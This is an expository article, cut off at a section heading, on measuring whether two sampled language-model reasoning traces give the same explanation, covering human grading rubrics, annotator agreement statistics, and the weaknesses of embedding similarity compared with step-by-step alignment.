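# How to tell whether two sampled reasoning traces give the same explanation

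## What counts as the same explanation, and do people agree?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from a weighted list of likely continuations. Asking it the same question twice therefore tends to produce two different texts. Often most of the text is a *reasoning trace*, free text in which the model sets out its reasoning before or alongside an answer. People also call a short trace a *rationale*. Users read traces to check an answer or learn from it, so it matters whether a second attempt would have given them the same explanation.

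A researcher can collect *independent samples*, which are outputs generated from the same prompt without access to one another. Two outputs have *answer agreement* when they reach the same final answer, whatever their reasoning, and a short script can usually check this. They have *trace agreement* when they give the same reasoning under a stated definition of sameness. Trace agreement is harder to check, because two sampled traces hardly ever match word for word and somebody has to decide which differences count.

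Six people meet, and each shakes hands once with each of the others. How many handshakes take place? Here are three invented traces for this puzzle.

- Trace A: "Each of the six people shakes hands with five others. Six times five is 30. That counts every handshake twice, once for each person in it, so the number of handshakes is 30 ÷ 2 = 15."
- Trace B: "Everyone in the group has five hands to shake, which makes 6 × 5 = 30. But a handshake takes two people, and the 30 includes it once from either side. Halving gives 15."
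- Trace C: "Let the six arrive one at a time, each greeting whoever is already there. The first greets nobody, the second greets one person, the third two, and so on up to the sixth, who greets five. 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15."

All three traces reach the same answer. Most readers would say that A and B give the same explanation in different words and that C gives a different one. Trace A overcounts and then corrects for it, while Trace C puts the people in an order so that no handshake is counted twice.

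People can also explain the same answer in different ways. *LiTEx* (2025) studied natural language inference, a task in which a reader decides whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Each of its 1,002 items had a single label and three explanations of that label by human writers, which a trained annotator sorted into eight kinds of reasoning, such as an appeal to word meaning or to an everyday fact. For 613 items (about 61%), the explanations fell under more than one kind. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight kinds to two data sets in which annotators had picked their own labels, and also found people using the same kind of reasoning to support different labels. In one example, two people both point out that the first sentence never mentions something, but one concludes that the matter is open and the other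 that the second sentence is false.

### What two traces can have in common

At least six things can be the same or different between two traces.

| Sense of sameness | Two traces are the same if they... | A and B | A and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | use the same words and symbols | no | no |
| Claims | assert the same things along the way | yes | hardly any |
| Steps | write out the same moves, cut equally fine | yes | no |
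| Order | put their shared steps in the same sequence | yes | nothing to compare |
| Approach | rest on the same underlying strategy | yes | no |
| Conclusion | end at the same answer | yes | yes |

The middle rows change together in these traces, but they can also change separately. Suppose we removed Trace A's remark about counting twice and left only the division by two. The approach and the answer would stay the same, but the trace would lose a claim, the only one that tells the reader why to halve. Moving the remark to the front of the trace would change the order but not the claims. Writing 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 instead of six times five would change only the granularity, meaning how finely the trace divides its steps. A trace that quotes the formula n(n − 1)/2 and substitutes n = 6 is harder to classify. The formula is what Trace A works out, but the formula alone doesn't explain why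 it holds.

Traces can share an approach and still differ in nearly everything above and below it in the table. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in several languages for the difference in annual premium between two $15,000 life insurance policies. The English, Spanish and Chinese traces all take a premium rate per $1,000 for each policy, scale it up by 15 and pick the nearest option. But they assume different rates, so their claims differ, and they reach three different conclusions, all wrong.

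Approach is also the sense of "same explanation" with the least clear boundaries. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts human solutions to 80 competition problems into strategy families, starting a new family when a solution has a different "decisive move", the step that fixes the form of the whole argument. It defines the families separately for each problem, because a label such as "casework" can mean different things in different problems. One problem asks how many towers eight cubes high a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One family of solutions notices that every such tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, which gives 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260. The other splits the towers by the colour of the leftover cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560. A model instead started from all 3⁸ colourings and subtracted those that use too many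 cubes of some colour. Its solution was coded into the family that splits by leftover colour, but another coder could reasonably have created a third family.

### Yes-or-no sameness and degrees of similarity

"Gives the same explanation as" sounds like an equivalence relation. Under such a relation, every trace is the same as itself. The relation is also symmetric, so if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A. And it is transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as D, then A is the same as D. These properties let us sort samples into non-overlapping groups and count the groups.

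A graded similarity score does not guarantee that traces can be sorted into consistent groups. Suppose a metric running from 0 to 1 gives 0.85 to traces P and Q, 0.85 to Q and R, and 0.60 to P and R. If a researcher calls everything above 0.80 "the same", P is the same as Q and Q is the same as R, but P is different from R, so no grouping fits all three results. Another cut-off would fix this case but may well cause the same problem in another. Human judgments can be inconsistent in the same way. A reader can accept each of a series of small edits as harmless, such as splitting a step or adding a claim, and still end up with a very different trace. Symmetry can also fail if the question is whether one trace could stand in for another, since a full trace covers everything in an abridged one but not the other way round.

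Logicians have looked for an equivalence relation on formal proofs, which should be the easiest case because every step is explicit. David Hilbert drafted a problem on the simplicity and sameness of proofs for his 1900 list of problems but left it out. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* still finds no satisfactory account of when two proofs use the same argument, and attributes this to the clutter of formal notation. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) tested the main candidates on proofs that there are infinitely many primes. A classical proposal counts two proofs as identical if they have the same normal form, which is what remains after unfolding every lemma and removing every detour. Euclid's proof and a version that routes it through a lemma have the same normal form. A third version spells out one divisibility step in more detail, and its normal form has 121 nodes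 where Euclid's has 78, so it counts as a different proof. When Nikolaou repeated the exercise in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, differently written versions of one argument never had the same normal form. Lean's built-in notion of identity is too coarse, since it treats all proofs of a statement as the same.

Even the graded measures disagreed. Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses open and closed sets, and measures based on what a proof depends on place it farthest from Euclid's. But when both proofs are run as programs on a supposedly complete list of primes, they return the same missing prime. Nikolaou recommends reporting a profile of distances at several levels instead of a single verdict. Reasoning traces are harder to compare than any of these proofs, since ordinary prose has no normal form to compute. According to *Identity of Proofs Based on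 Normalization and Generality*, it can seem pretty hopeless to decide whether even two textbook proofs of Pythagoras's theorem are the same using the formal criteria alone.

That leaves human judgment. Nikolaou thinks mathematicians judge whether two proofs are the same quickly and fairly consistently, but gives no data and lists collecting human ratings as a next step. Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, holds that mathematicians often disagree and that no clear criteria exist. Mathematicians tend to regard a Greek geometric proof rewritten in algebra as essentially the same proof, while historians tend to regard it as a different one. When Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim published a revised proof of Arnold's conjecture, Kenji Fukaya, who had first proved it with Kaoru Ono, saw only minor technicalities in the changes, while others thought the clarifications too substantial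 to dismiss. Wagner also compares Hilbert's infinite hotel with a fourteenth-century argument by Thomas Bradwardine. Both reassign the members of one infinite collection to part of another, but Bradwardine takes the result as proof that infinite collections cannot exist.

Somebody found each of these cases worth arguing about, and in two of them credit for a result or the interpretation of history was at stake. The cases show that people sometimes disagree, but they are weak evidence of how often. Estimating the rate of disagreement requires giving many pairs to several readers with the same instructions.

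### Two rubrics for human readers

Sun and colleagues studied whether a model gives comparable reasons to people who ask in different languages. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each benchmark question in English and again in Chinese or Spanish, using translated prompts, and the study kept only pairs in which both answers were correct. Four bilingual volunteers per language pair read the traces, and at least two of them gave each item one of three grades.

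- *Same*: the same key claims and the same logical path. Differences of wording or translation do not matter.
- *Partially different*: largely the same reasoning with a real difference in one part, such as a step that one trace leaves out or merges into another.
- *Substantially different*: another strategy, another way of breaking up the problem, other premises or evidence, or another logical order of the core steps.

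When annotators graded a pair below "same", they also ticked the type of difference: wording, granularity, a missing step or claim, strategy, or order. They separately marked yes or no for whether the difference would change what a reviewer concluded from the trace. They had instructions to ignore correctness and to choose the more different grade when torn between two.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question about mathematics. They counted two solutions as different approaches if the solutions "diverge meaningfully" in at least one of three respects: the mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, for instance), how the problem is set up (a helper function or direct substitution), and the viewpoint (coordinates or classical geometry). Here the pairs do come from resampling. For each of 20 problems from the MATH data set, Lee and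 colleagues drew many solutions from language models and built four pairs, each time from a single model's correct solutions. Two annotators labeled each pair "same approach" or "different approach". They came from a group of seventeen, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field.

Both rubrics would group Traces A and B together and keep C apart, but they differ on the edited versions of Trace A. The version without the remark about counting twice is "partially different" under Sun and colleagues' rubric, whereas an annotator with only Lee's two options would most likely call it the same approach. The version with the remark moved to the front could even get Sun's lowest grade if the reader takes it as a new logical order of the core steps, while Lee's definition doesn't mention order. The two sets of human reference labels (the judgments used to test a metric)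 therefore measure different things, and a metric could do well on either and fail on the other without being badly designed.

Both rubrics require judgment. Annotators must decide how much divergence is "meaningful", and Lee's instruction sheet was looser than the definition behind it. Annotators were asked to judge the high-level approach, with tools, set-up and viewpoint listed as things to consider. In Sun's study, pairs that differ only in wording count as "same", and annotators skipped the tags for pairs they graded "same". They still ticked the wording tag at rates of roughly 0.2 in the English–Spanish study. Some of those pairs may also have differed in substance, but some annotators perhaps found wording hard to disregard.

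### How far the annotators agreed

Lee's annotators gave matching labels to 80% of the 80 pairs. Before calling that high or low, one has to ask how often they would have matched by luck. Two people who toss coins over a "same or different" question agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, takes the luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

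Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at their usual frequencies without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lee and colleagues do not report a kappa for these labels, but they chose the pairs so that, by their own reading, half used the same approach and half used different ones. If the annotators used the two labels about equally often, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.6.

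The kappa that corresponds to a given level of raw agreement depends heavily on the material. *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025) had two mathematics teachers rate students' handwritten drawings, and their 76% raw agreement gave a weighted kappa of only 0.45. *AVCORP* (2026), which evaluates reasoning traces from a hidden-role game, includes an extreme case in which both human annotators passed all 200 traces and a model acting as judge passed 199. Kappa between the two humans is undefined, because expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Between either human and the model it is exactly 0, despite 99.5% agreement. The same problem would arise in any study of a very consistent model, where nearly every pair of traces deserves the label "same". Researchers avoid it by balancing their samples, as Lee did, or by using a statistic that ignores how rare a label is, as *AVCORP* does.

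Sun and colleagues had three ordered grades and a varying number of raters per item, which Cohen's kappa cannot handle, so they used Krippendorff's alpha. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The ordinal version of alpha counts a disagreement between "same" and "substantially different" more heavily than one between neighbouring grades. Alpha was 0.41 for the 60 English–Chinese pairs and 0.58 for the 60 English–Spanish pairs, so readers disagreed 59% and 42% as much, respectively, as they would have by labelling at random. Sun and colleagues call this agreement moderate.

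The lower agreement on Chinese has no obvious cause. The two groups of volunteers also labelled the same 12 English–English pairs, where their agreement was similar (0.61 and 0.59) and their average grades were almost the same. This suggests that neither group was more careless, and hints that comparing across languages lowers agreement somewhat, though 12 pairs are very few. Time spent may also explain the difference, since the English–Chinese work took each volunteer under half an hour and the English–Spanish work took up to an hour and a half.

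Other studies asked people to classify reasoning rather than compare two traces, and their agreement figures vary widely. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators looked for reasoning patterns in traces from two versions of one Qwen3 model, one of which was trained to reason at length.

| Study | What annotators decided | Where the texts came from | Agreement |
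| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | one of three grades of sameness | one model, translated prompts; 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs | α 0.41 and 0.58 |
| Lee and colleagues | same or different approach | resampled solutions, one model per pair; 80 pairs | 80% raw |
| *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* | which reasoning pattern a trace follows | 34 traces from each of two models | κ 0.29 on the reasoning model, 0.48 under another scheme |
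| Yang and colleagues | which strategy family a solution belongs to | human solutions to 30 problems | κ 0.865 (93.3% raw) |
| *LiTEx* | one of eight kinds of reasoning | 201 human explanations | κ 0.862 |
| Hong and colleagues | the same eight kinds | 100 human explanations from each of two data sets | κ 0.828 and 0.792 |

The high agreement values were all measured under conditions that made agreement easier. Yang's coders had often given their strategy families different names, so the study matched the corresponding families before measuring agreement, which partly settled in advance whether two coders saw the same strategy. In *LiTEx*, the explanations were about a sentence long, and annotators sorted them using a list of guiding questions. Agreeing on a category also doesn't establish that two explanations are the same, since both can appeal to everyday facts but cite quite different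 ones. Reasoning patterns in model traces were harder to label, and annotators disagreed over traces that gave mixed signals. For example, a trace might solve the handshake puzzle by halving and then check the result by letting people arrive one at a time. A form with two boxes has no option for a trace that contains both approaches.

Agreement also varied by subject, with Lee's annotators agreeing on 91% of pairs in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. With four pairs per problem, those percentages fit 40 matches out of 44 in algebra and 24 out of 36 in the other two fields together. By the same rough conversion as before, 67% is a kappa of about a third. The handshake puzzle is a counting problem, so the clear contrast between Traces A and C may make agreement in that field look easier than it is. Lee's set probably has the same effect, since the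 authors included a problem only if they could find two clear pairs of each type among its solutions. The 80% comes from this selected and balanced set, and agreement on pairs drawn at random from a model's output could be lower.

The two annotators disagreed on 16 pairs, a fifth of the reference set. Lee and colleagues labeled those pairs themselves, so the set is complete.

### What noisy labels do to a metric's score

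A metric's *reliability* is how consistent its results are when one repeats the measurement or changes something that should make no difference. Its *validity* is how closely the results track what it is meant to measure. A program that compares the word counts of two traces is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid way to tell Trace C from Trace B. Matching final answers is just as reliable and always puts A and C together. A metric can therefore be reliable without being valid, but one whose scores vary at random cannot track anything closely.

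Researchers usually test validity by correlating a metric with human reference labels, and those labels have a reliability of their own. Suppose every pair of traces has some true degree of sameness T, and the average human rating X equals T plus random error. The reliability of the rating is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. If the error has nothing to do with the metric M, it follows that

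correlation(M, X) = correlation(M, T) × √(reliability of X)

Because human ratings are not perfectly reliable, even a perfect metric would correlate with them at less than 1. The maximum correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Sun and colleagues put the reliability of their averaged ratings at 0.81 for English–Spanish and 0.61 for English–Chinese, which gives maximums of 0.90 and 0.78. Dividing a metric's observed correlation by the maximum corrects for the unreliability of the ratings. This raises the correlation of their step-alignment score from 0.44 to 0.49 for English–Spanish and from 0.371 to 0.47 for English–Chinese.

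The 0.81 is higher than the alpha of 0.58 for the same labels because alpha measures how well individual raters agree, while 0.81 is the reliability of their average, in which some individual errors cancel. For three raters, the usual formula for averaged ratings gives 3 × 0.58 / (1 + 2 × 0.58) ≈ 0.81. More annotators per pair would therefore raise the cap, and would cost less than most other improvements to such a study.

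The correction should not carry much weight, and Sun and colleagues keep the uncorrected figures as their headline. With 60 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from 0.23 to 0.62, so the added 0.05 is small next to the sampling error. Even a correlation of 0.49 would leave about three quarters of the variation in the grades unaccounted for, and label noise could no longer explain it. The derivation also assumes that annotators err independently. If they share a bias, such as grading a pair as more different whenever one trace is much longer, the formula treats that bias as part of the true grade. Estimated reliability is then high, and a metric that only responds to length appears valid.

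## What does the similarity of two whole-trace embeddings measure?

A quick automatic way to compare two traces is to turn each one into a vector, or list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and measure how close the two vectors are. A program called an encoder produces the embeddings. It is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, so researchers use closeness as a stand-in for sameness of meaning. *Whole-trace similarity* is the closeness of the embeddings of two complete traces, expressed as a single number.

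### From a trace to one vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a vector to each. Its layers then adjust each token's vector according to the tokens around it. Finally, pooling reduces these vectors to one, for instance by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's. The resulting vector has the same size however long the text is. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested an encoder that outputs 320 numbers whether the input is one sentence or a full page.

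The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors a and b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. Some studies report the cosine distance, 1 − cos(a, b), so that a larger number means a greater difference.

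Any connection between this formula and meaning comes from training the encoder to place chosen pairs of texts close together. What counts as similar therefore depends on the training task, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out. An encoder trained to find passages that answer a search query has to be good at recognising topics, and every solution to the handshake puzzle has the same topic.

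### Length limits, position and order

Encoders accept a limited number of tokens, and anything beyond the limit has no effect on the vector. LaBSE, the multilingual encoder that Sun and colleagues used for single reasoning steps, accepts only 256 tokens, while their full traces often ran past 1,000. LaBSE would compare only the openings of two such traces, not the conclusions. Sun and colleagues found the resulting scores uninformative and switched to BGE-M3, which accepts about 8,000 tokens, for whole traces.

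A sentence's position affects the embedding even when the text fits within the limit. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) estimated how much each sentence contributes to a document's embedding. The first sentence counted most, even after the sentences were shuffled. A reasoning trace often opens by restating the problem, as other traces do, and reaches its corrections and conclusion near the end.

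A whole-trace embedding can also lose the order of the steps. An encoder that averaged fixed word vectors would lose it completely, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Modern encoders keep some information about order, since each token's vector depends on its neighbours, but little of it may reach the final score. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing a five-step English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop with a direct Chinese translation and with Chinese versions altered in known ways.

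| Chinese version | Whole-trace cosine with the English original |
| --- | --- |
| direct translation | 0.851 |
| one intermediate step left out | 0.848 |
| all steps in reverse order | 0.834 |
| some steps merged | 0.826 |
| concrete dates replaced by general historical claims | 0.779 |
| unrelated trace about corporate governance | 0.346 |

Reversing the whole argument lowered the cosine by 0.017, and leaving out a step lowered it by 0.003. The unrelated trace scored far lower, although it also ended in "no". These figures come from one constructed example and will differ elsewhere, but they suggest that the cosine detects a change of subject much better than a change in the argument.

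### Negation and altered facts

Suppose we changed "twice" to "once" in Trace A's claim that 30 "counts every handshake twice". The argument for halving would no longer hold, but nearly every word would stay the same. Several recent tests measure how much an embedding changes after an edit like this.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the cosine to 0.98.

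Adeola ran a much larger test of altered facts. A language model produced two versions of each source text. One was a near-copy with a single fact or logical relation changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and the other was a rewrite that kept all the facts but changed the style. Across 8,327 test texts, the average cosine similarity to the source was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. The encoder placed the near-copy closer to the source than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases.

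Length explains part of this result, because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrite had grown least, the altered copies scored higher by an average of 0.119. Retraining the encoder on such examples helped somewhat, but it still scored the faithful rewrite higher only 29% of the time. Its scores also became so closely grouped that even contradictory sentence pairs from another data set averaged 0.80.

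Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, shows that embeddings do contain some information about negation. The paper studies software checks that use a cosine cut-off to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. One such check nevertheless accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

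Frias then separated the effect of meaning from the effect of wording. He measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen reversed pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the reversals kept most of the original words and the faithful versions replaced them, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. When reversals and faithful versions shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90.

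Some encoders therefore detect a reversal, but differences in wording usually affect the similarity more. The evidence is limited, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at matched wording were clearly better than chance. Frias also tested instructions, not reasoning traces. Still, sampled traces routinely differ in wording, and a researcher can't match their word overlap in advance.

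### The flip-pair study

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) applied whole-trace similarity to cases where the answer had changed. He took 200 factual questions, half about the subjects in his source data with the most Wikipedia views and half about those with the fewest. For each question, he gave the model a plausible wrong answer, presented as coming from a document. He tested eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice because each ran with and without a separate thinking stage.

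The paired traces came from changing the instructions, not from resampling. Under one instruction, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user presented a contradicting document and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Under the other, the model was told to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Only the 100 obscure questions appeared under both instructions, so the comparison of traces uses only those. Most models ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random choice.

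A *flip pair* consists of two traces from the same model on the same question, one accepting the document's answer and one keeping to the correct answer. The 71 flip pairs made up about a fifth of the usable pairs. Before comparing the traces, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "you mentioned", "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", so that references to the instructions would not account for the result. He then embedded the traces with a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

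- Flip pairs had an average cosine of 0.784.
- Pairs with the same answer averaged 0.817.
- Random pairs of traces from one model on different questions averaged 0.140.

The difference between flip pairs and same-answer pairs was statistically detectable (p = 0.010) but small, about a third of a standard deviation. In one flip pair, Claude was asked about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both traces describe a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and taught guitar. One then suggests there may be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, while the other rejects the claim. The cosine between the two traces is 0.916.

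Jeripity Venkata repeated the comparison with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.45 standard deviations, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one encoder. But ROUGE-L also gives little weight to a single decisive word, so both metrics could have missed the same change.

GPT-4o was an exception, with flip pairs scoring 0.132 lower than same-answer pairs (95% interval 0.077 to 0.188). Jeripity Venkata read five of these flip pairs and found that the model gave specific facts under one instruction, such as a birthplace in Norway, and replied under the other that it didn't know. No other model showed a reliable difference, but none had more than 13 flip pairs and DeepSeek R1 had only three. For Llama and both versions of Claude, flip pairs were slightly more similar than same-answer pairs, by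 amounts that chance could explain.

The overall gap of 0.033 is an average of the models' gaps, weighted by each model's number of flip pairs. GPT-4o's 12 pairs account for about two thirds of it, and without them the gap would be about 0.013.

### Did the reasoning stay the same, or did the metric miss the change?

Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a trace displays what the model knows about the subject, and that this display stays much the same whichever answer the model gives. The Seki example fits this well, and so does the GPT-4o result. GPT-4o's score fell when the facts in its traces changed, which shows that the metric can detect a large enough change in content.

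The tests of negation and altered facts support a different reading. If two texts can have a cosine of 0.99 when one of them contains a false fact, a trace could change the claim that decides the answer and still score close to its counterpart. In the Seki traces, that claim is that a second man with the same name may exist. It takes up one sentence among several that are almost the same in both traces.

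Removing the attribution phrases adds to the difficulty. When a document contradicts what a model has learned, choosing which source to trust is a large part of the reasoning, and that choice may appear in the trace through phrases like "based on my knowledge". Leaving them in would also have been a problem, because the two instructions tend to produce different phrases regardless of the answer. The study also excluded responses that gave neither answer, which made up 22% to 51% of each model's responses to obscure questions under the first instruction. Some of these were hedged, and their reasoning may have varied more.

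To help separate the two readings, a researcher could rewrite only the claim in a trace that decides the answer, then compute the cosine between the embeddings of the original and edited traces. If the edit lowered the cosine only slightly, a small gap between flip pairs and same-answer pairs would be weak evidence about whether the reasoning had changed. Human grades for the 71 pairs would also help. Without either, the study gives good evidence that the recited facts stay similar, but weak evidence that the justification does.

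### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

Jeripity Venkata summarises the result by saying that flip pairs keep 96% of the similarity of same-answer pairs, which is 0.784 / 0.817. This ratio treats a cosine of 0 as the score of unrelated texts, but his unrelated traces scored 0.140. A better summary uses a *floor*, the score that a metric gives to unrelated texts, and a *ceiling*, its score for texts known to mean the same:

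rescaled score = (raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On a scale where random pairs score 0 and same-answer pairs score 1, flip pairs score (0.784 − 0.140) / (0.817 − 0.140) = 0.95. Correcting for the similarity of random pairs makes little difference here because that similarity is low.

The 0.95 means that flip pairs lie 95% of the way from random pairs to same-answer pairs, not that 95% of their reasoning is the same. Same-answer pairs are a questionable ceiling, because two traces can reach the same answer for different reasons, and these traces also came from different instructions. If, hypothetically, faithful paraphrases of one trace had a raw similarity of 0.95 with this encoder, using them as the ceiling would rescale flip pairs to 0.80 and same-answer pairs to 0.84. The floor also inflates the score, because random pairs concern different questions and two traces score well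 above them merely by being about the same person.

Sun and colleagues use this kind of rescaling on single sentences, because the same raw cosine means different things in different language pairs. Their floor is the average cosine between sentences from different questions. Their ceiling is the 90th percentile of the cosines between sentences and their machine translations, capped at 0.98. In one data set, the floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 depending on the languages. With a ceiling of 0.95, a raw cosine of 0.60 would become 0.56 at the lowest floor and 0.38 at the highest.

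Rescaling makes scores easier to read, but it can't make a metric more sensitive. Within one language pair, it preserves the ranking of text pairs, except for ties at the ends of the scale. If an altered copy scores higher than a faithful rewrite before rescaling, it can't score lower afterwards. In the Aristotle example, the reversed argument scores 0.97 when the translation sets the ceiling and the unrelated trace sets the floor. Sun and colleagues warn that only the two ends of the scale are fixed, so a middle value such as 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two language pairs.

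The usable range of cosine similarity can be very narrow. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rewrite traces so that they are less useful for training a competing model but keep their information for human readers. The method removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of its supporting steps. With the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the average cosine similarity between the originals and the rewrites was 0.950. Summaries of the same traces, which leave out much of the detail, still scored 0.889.

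The summaries' score of 0.889 doesn't show on its own how much was lost. Whether the 0.061 gap between the summaries and the rewrites is large depends on how unrelated traces score, which Ding and colleagues don't report. The summaries would lie 92% of the way from the unrelated traces' score to the rewrites' score if unrelated traces scored 0.20, but only 59% of the way if they scored 0.80.

Similarity scores in a narrow range can still be enough for ranking. When Ding and colleagues used each original trace to search among all the rewrites and summaries, the best match was a rewrite of that trace 90.1% of the time and a summary of it 7.3% of the time. But the rewrites kept far more of the original wording than the summaries did, so the results may reflect shared words as much as shared information.

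### Shared text and paraphrase

In mathematics, whole-trace similarity has to distinguish between different approaches to the same problem. It often fails, and Lee and colleagues identified two causes using their human-labelled pairs, the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and a second metric that counts shared two-word sequences.

The similarity of two whole-trace embeddings partly reflects text that most solutions to a problem contain whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, common set-up steps and answer formatting. Lee and colleagues measured this overlap by finding, for each word in a solution, the share of correct solutions to that problem that contain it, then averaging these shares over the words and the solutions. The median across problems was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both metrics were much worse at separating same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs.

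The 61.2% probably overstates how much mathematical content the solutions share, because the calculation also counts words like "the". The comparison also has only about ten problems on each side of the median, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as difficulty or subject.

The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten without changing their approach. The lighter rewrites changed only local wording or notation, such as y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, while the heavier ones also changed the overall presentation. Even the lighter rewrites pushed same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs were, and the heavier ones added little more distance.

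This comparison is somewhat lopsided, because only the same-approach pairs were rewritten. Rewriting the different-approach pairs too might have kept some of the gap between the two kinds. But the failure also occurs without rewriting. In one case from real model outputs, two solutions use the discriminant of a quadratic but differ in their algebra, while a third uses another method with notation similar to that of one of the first two. Both metrics rate the pair with similar notation as closer than the pair that uses the discriminant.

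A high score can come mostly from the shared problem, and wording can then decide which pair of traces scores higher. Suppose a trace's vector has three parts at right angles to each other: one for what all solutions to the problem share, one for wording and one for approach. Suppose also that these make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the vector's squared length, and that a part which differs between two traces adds nothing to their cosine. Two traces with the same approach in different words then score 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, while two with different approaches in matching words score 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly.

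If whole-trace similarity mostly reflects topic and wording, it should be a poor guide to whether people judge two traces to give the same reasoning. The grades Sun and colleagues collected from volunteers are consistent with this. Whole-trace cosine similarity correlated with the grades at 0.03 for English–Spanish pairs and −0.07 for English–Chinese pairs, whereas the step-alignment score from the same study did correlate with the grades. A weak relationship is still possible, since the 95% interval for English–Spanish runs from −0.21 to 0.26.

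## Does comparing traces step by step work better?

A whole-trace embedding compresses pages of reasoning into one vector, so the similarity score hardly changes when a trace leaves out a step or reverses the argument. *Step alignment* instead matches each step of one trace to the most similar step of the other, then scores how much of each trace the other covers. Sun and colleagues based their main metric on step alignment and compared it with whole-trace similarity on the same traces and human grades.

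### From two traces to one score

The models in this study were told to write numbered steps, with one logical step under each header. The headers stayed in English ("Step 1:", "Step 2:") even when the rest was in Hindi or Arabic. A short program splits each trace at the headers, or at paragraph breaks as a last resort. In the run that Sun and colleagues audited most closely, the program found steps in all but one of 3,206 traces. It also splits each step into sentences, which the encoder LaBSE embeds. The method then rescales the cosine similarities between sentences using a floor and a ceiling for each language pair, as described in the previous section.

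To compare two steps, the method takes each sentence in the first step, finds its most similar sentence in the second, and averages these best scores. The average measures how well the second step covers the first. A second average, computed in the other direction, measures how well the first covers the second. The method combines the two coverages, p and r, into an F1 score:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

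F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall. A one-sentence step that reappears inside a long step therefore doesn't get a perfect score, because most of the long step has no match in the short one.

Comparing every step of one trace with every step of the other fills a table. Suppose the first trace has three steps and the second has two:

| | Second trace, step 1 | Second trace, step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
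| First trace, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First trace, step 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| First trace, step 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The method now repeats the same procedure on whole steps. The best matches for the first trace's steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.70. The best matches for the second trace's steps are 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. The *structural similarity* S is the F1 of these two coverages:

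S = 2 × 0.70 × 0.85 / (0.70 + 0.85) = 0.77

Every step in the second trace has a good match in the first, but the first trace's third step has no real counterpart in the second, which lowers S. The matching is *greedy*, meaning that each step is paired with its best match regardless of how the other steps are paired. Two steps can therefore share a match, which partly allows for traces that divide the same content differently.

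### Scoring the order separately

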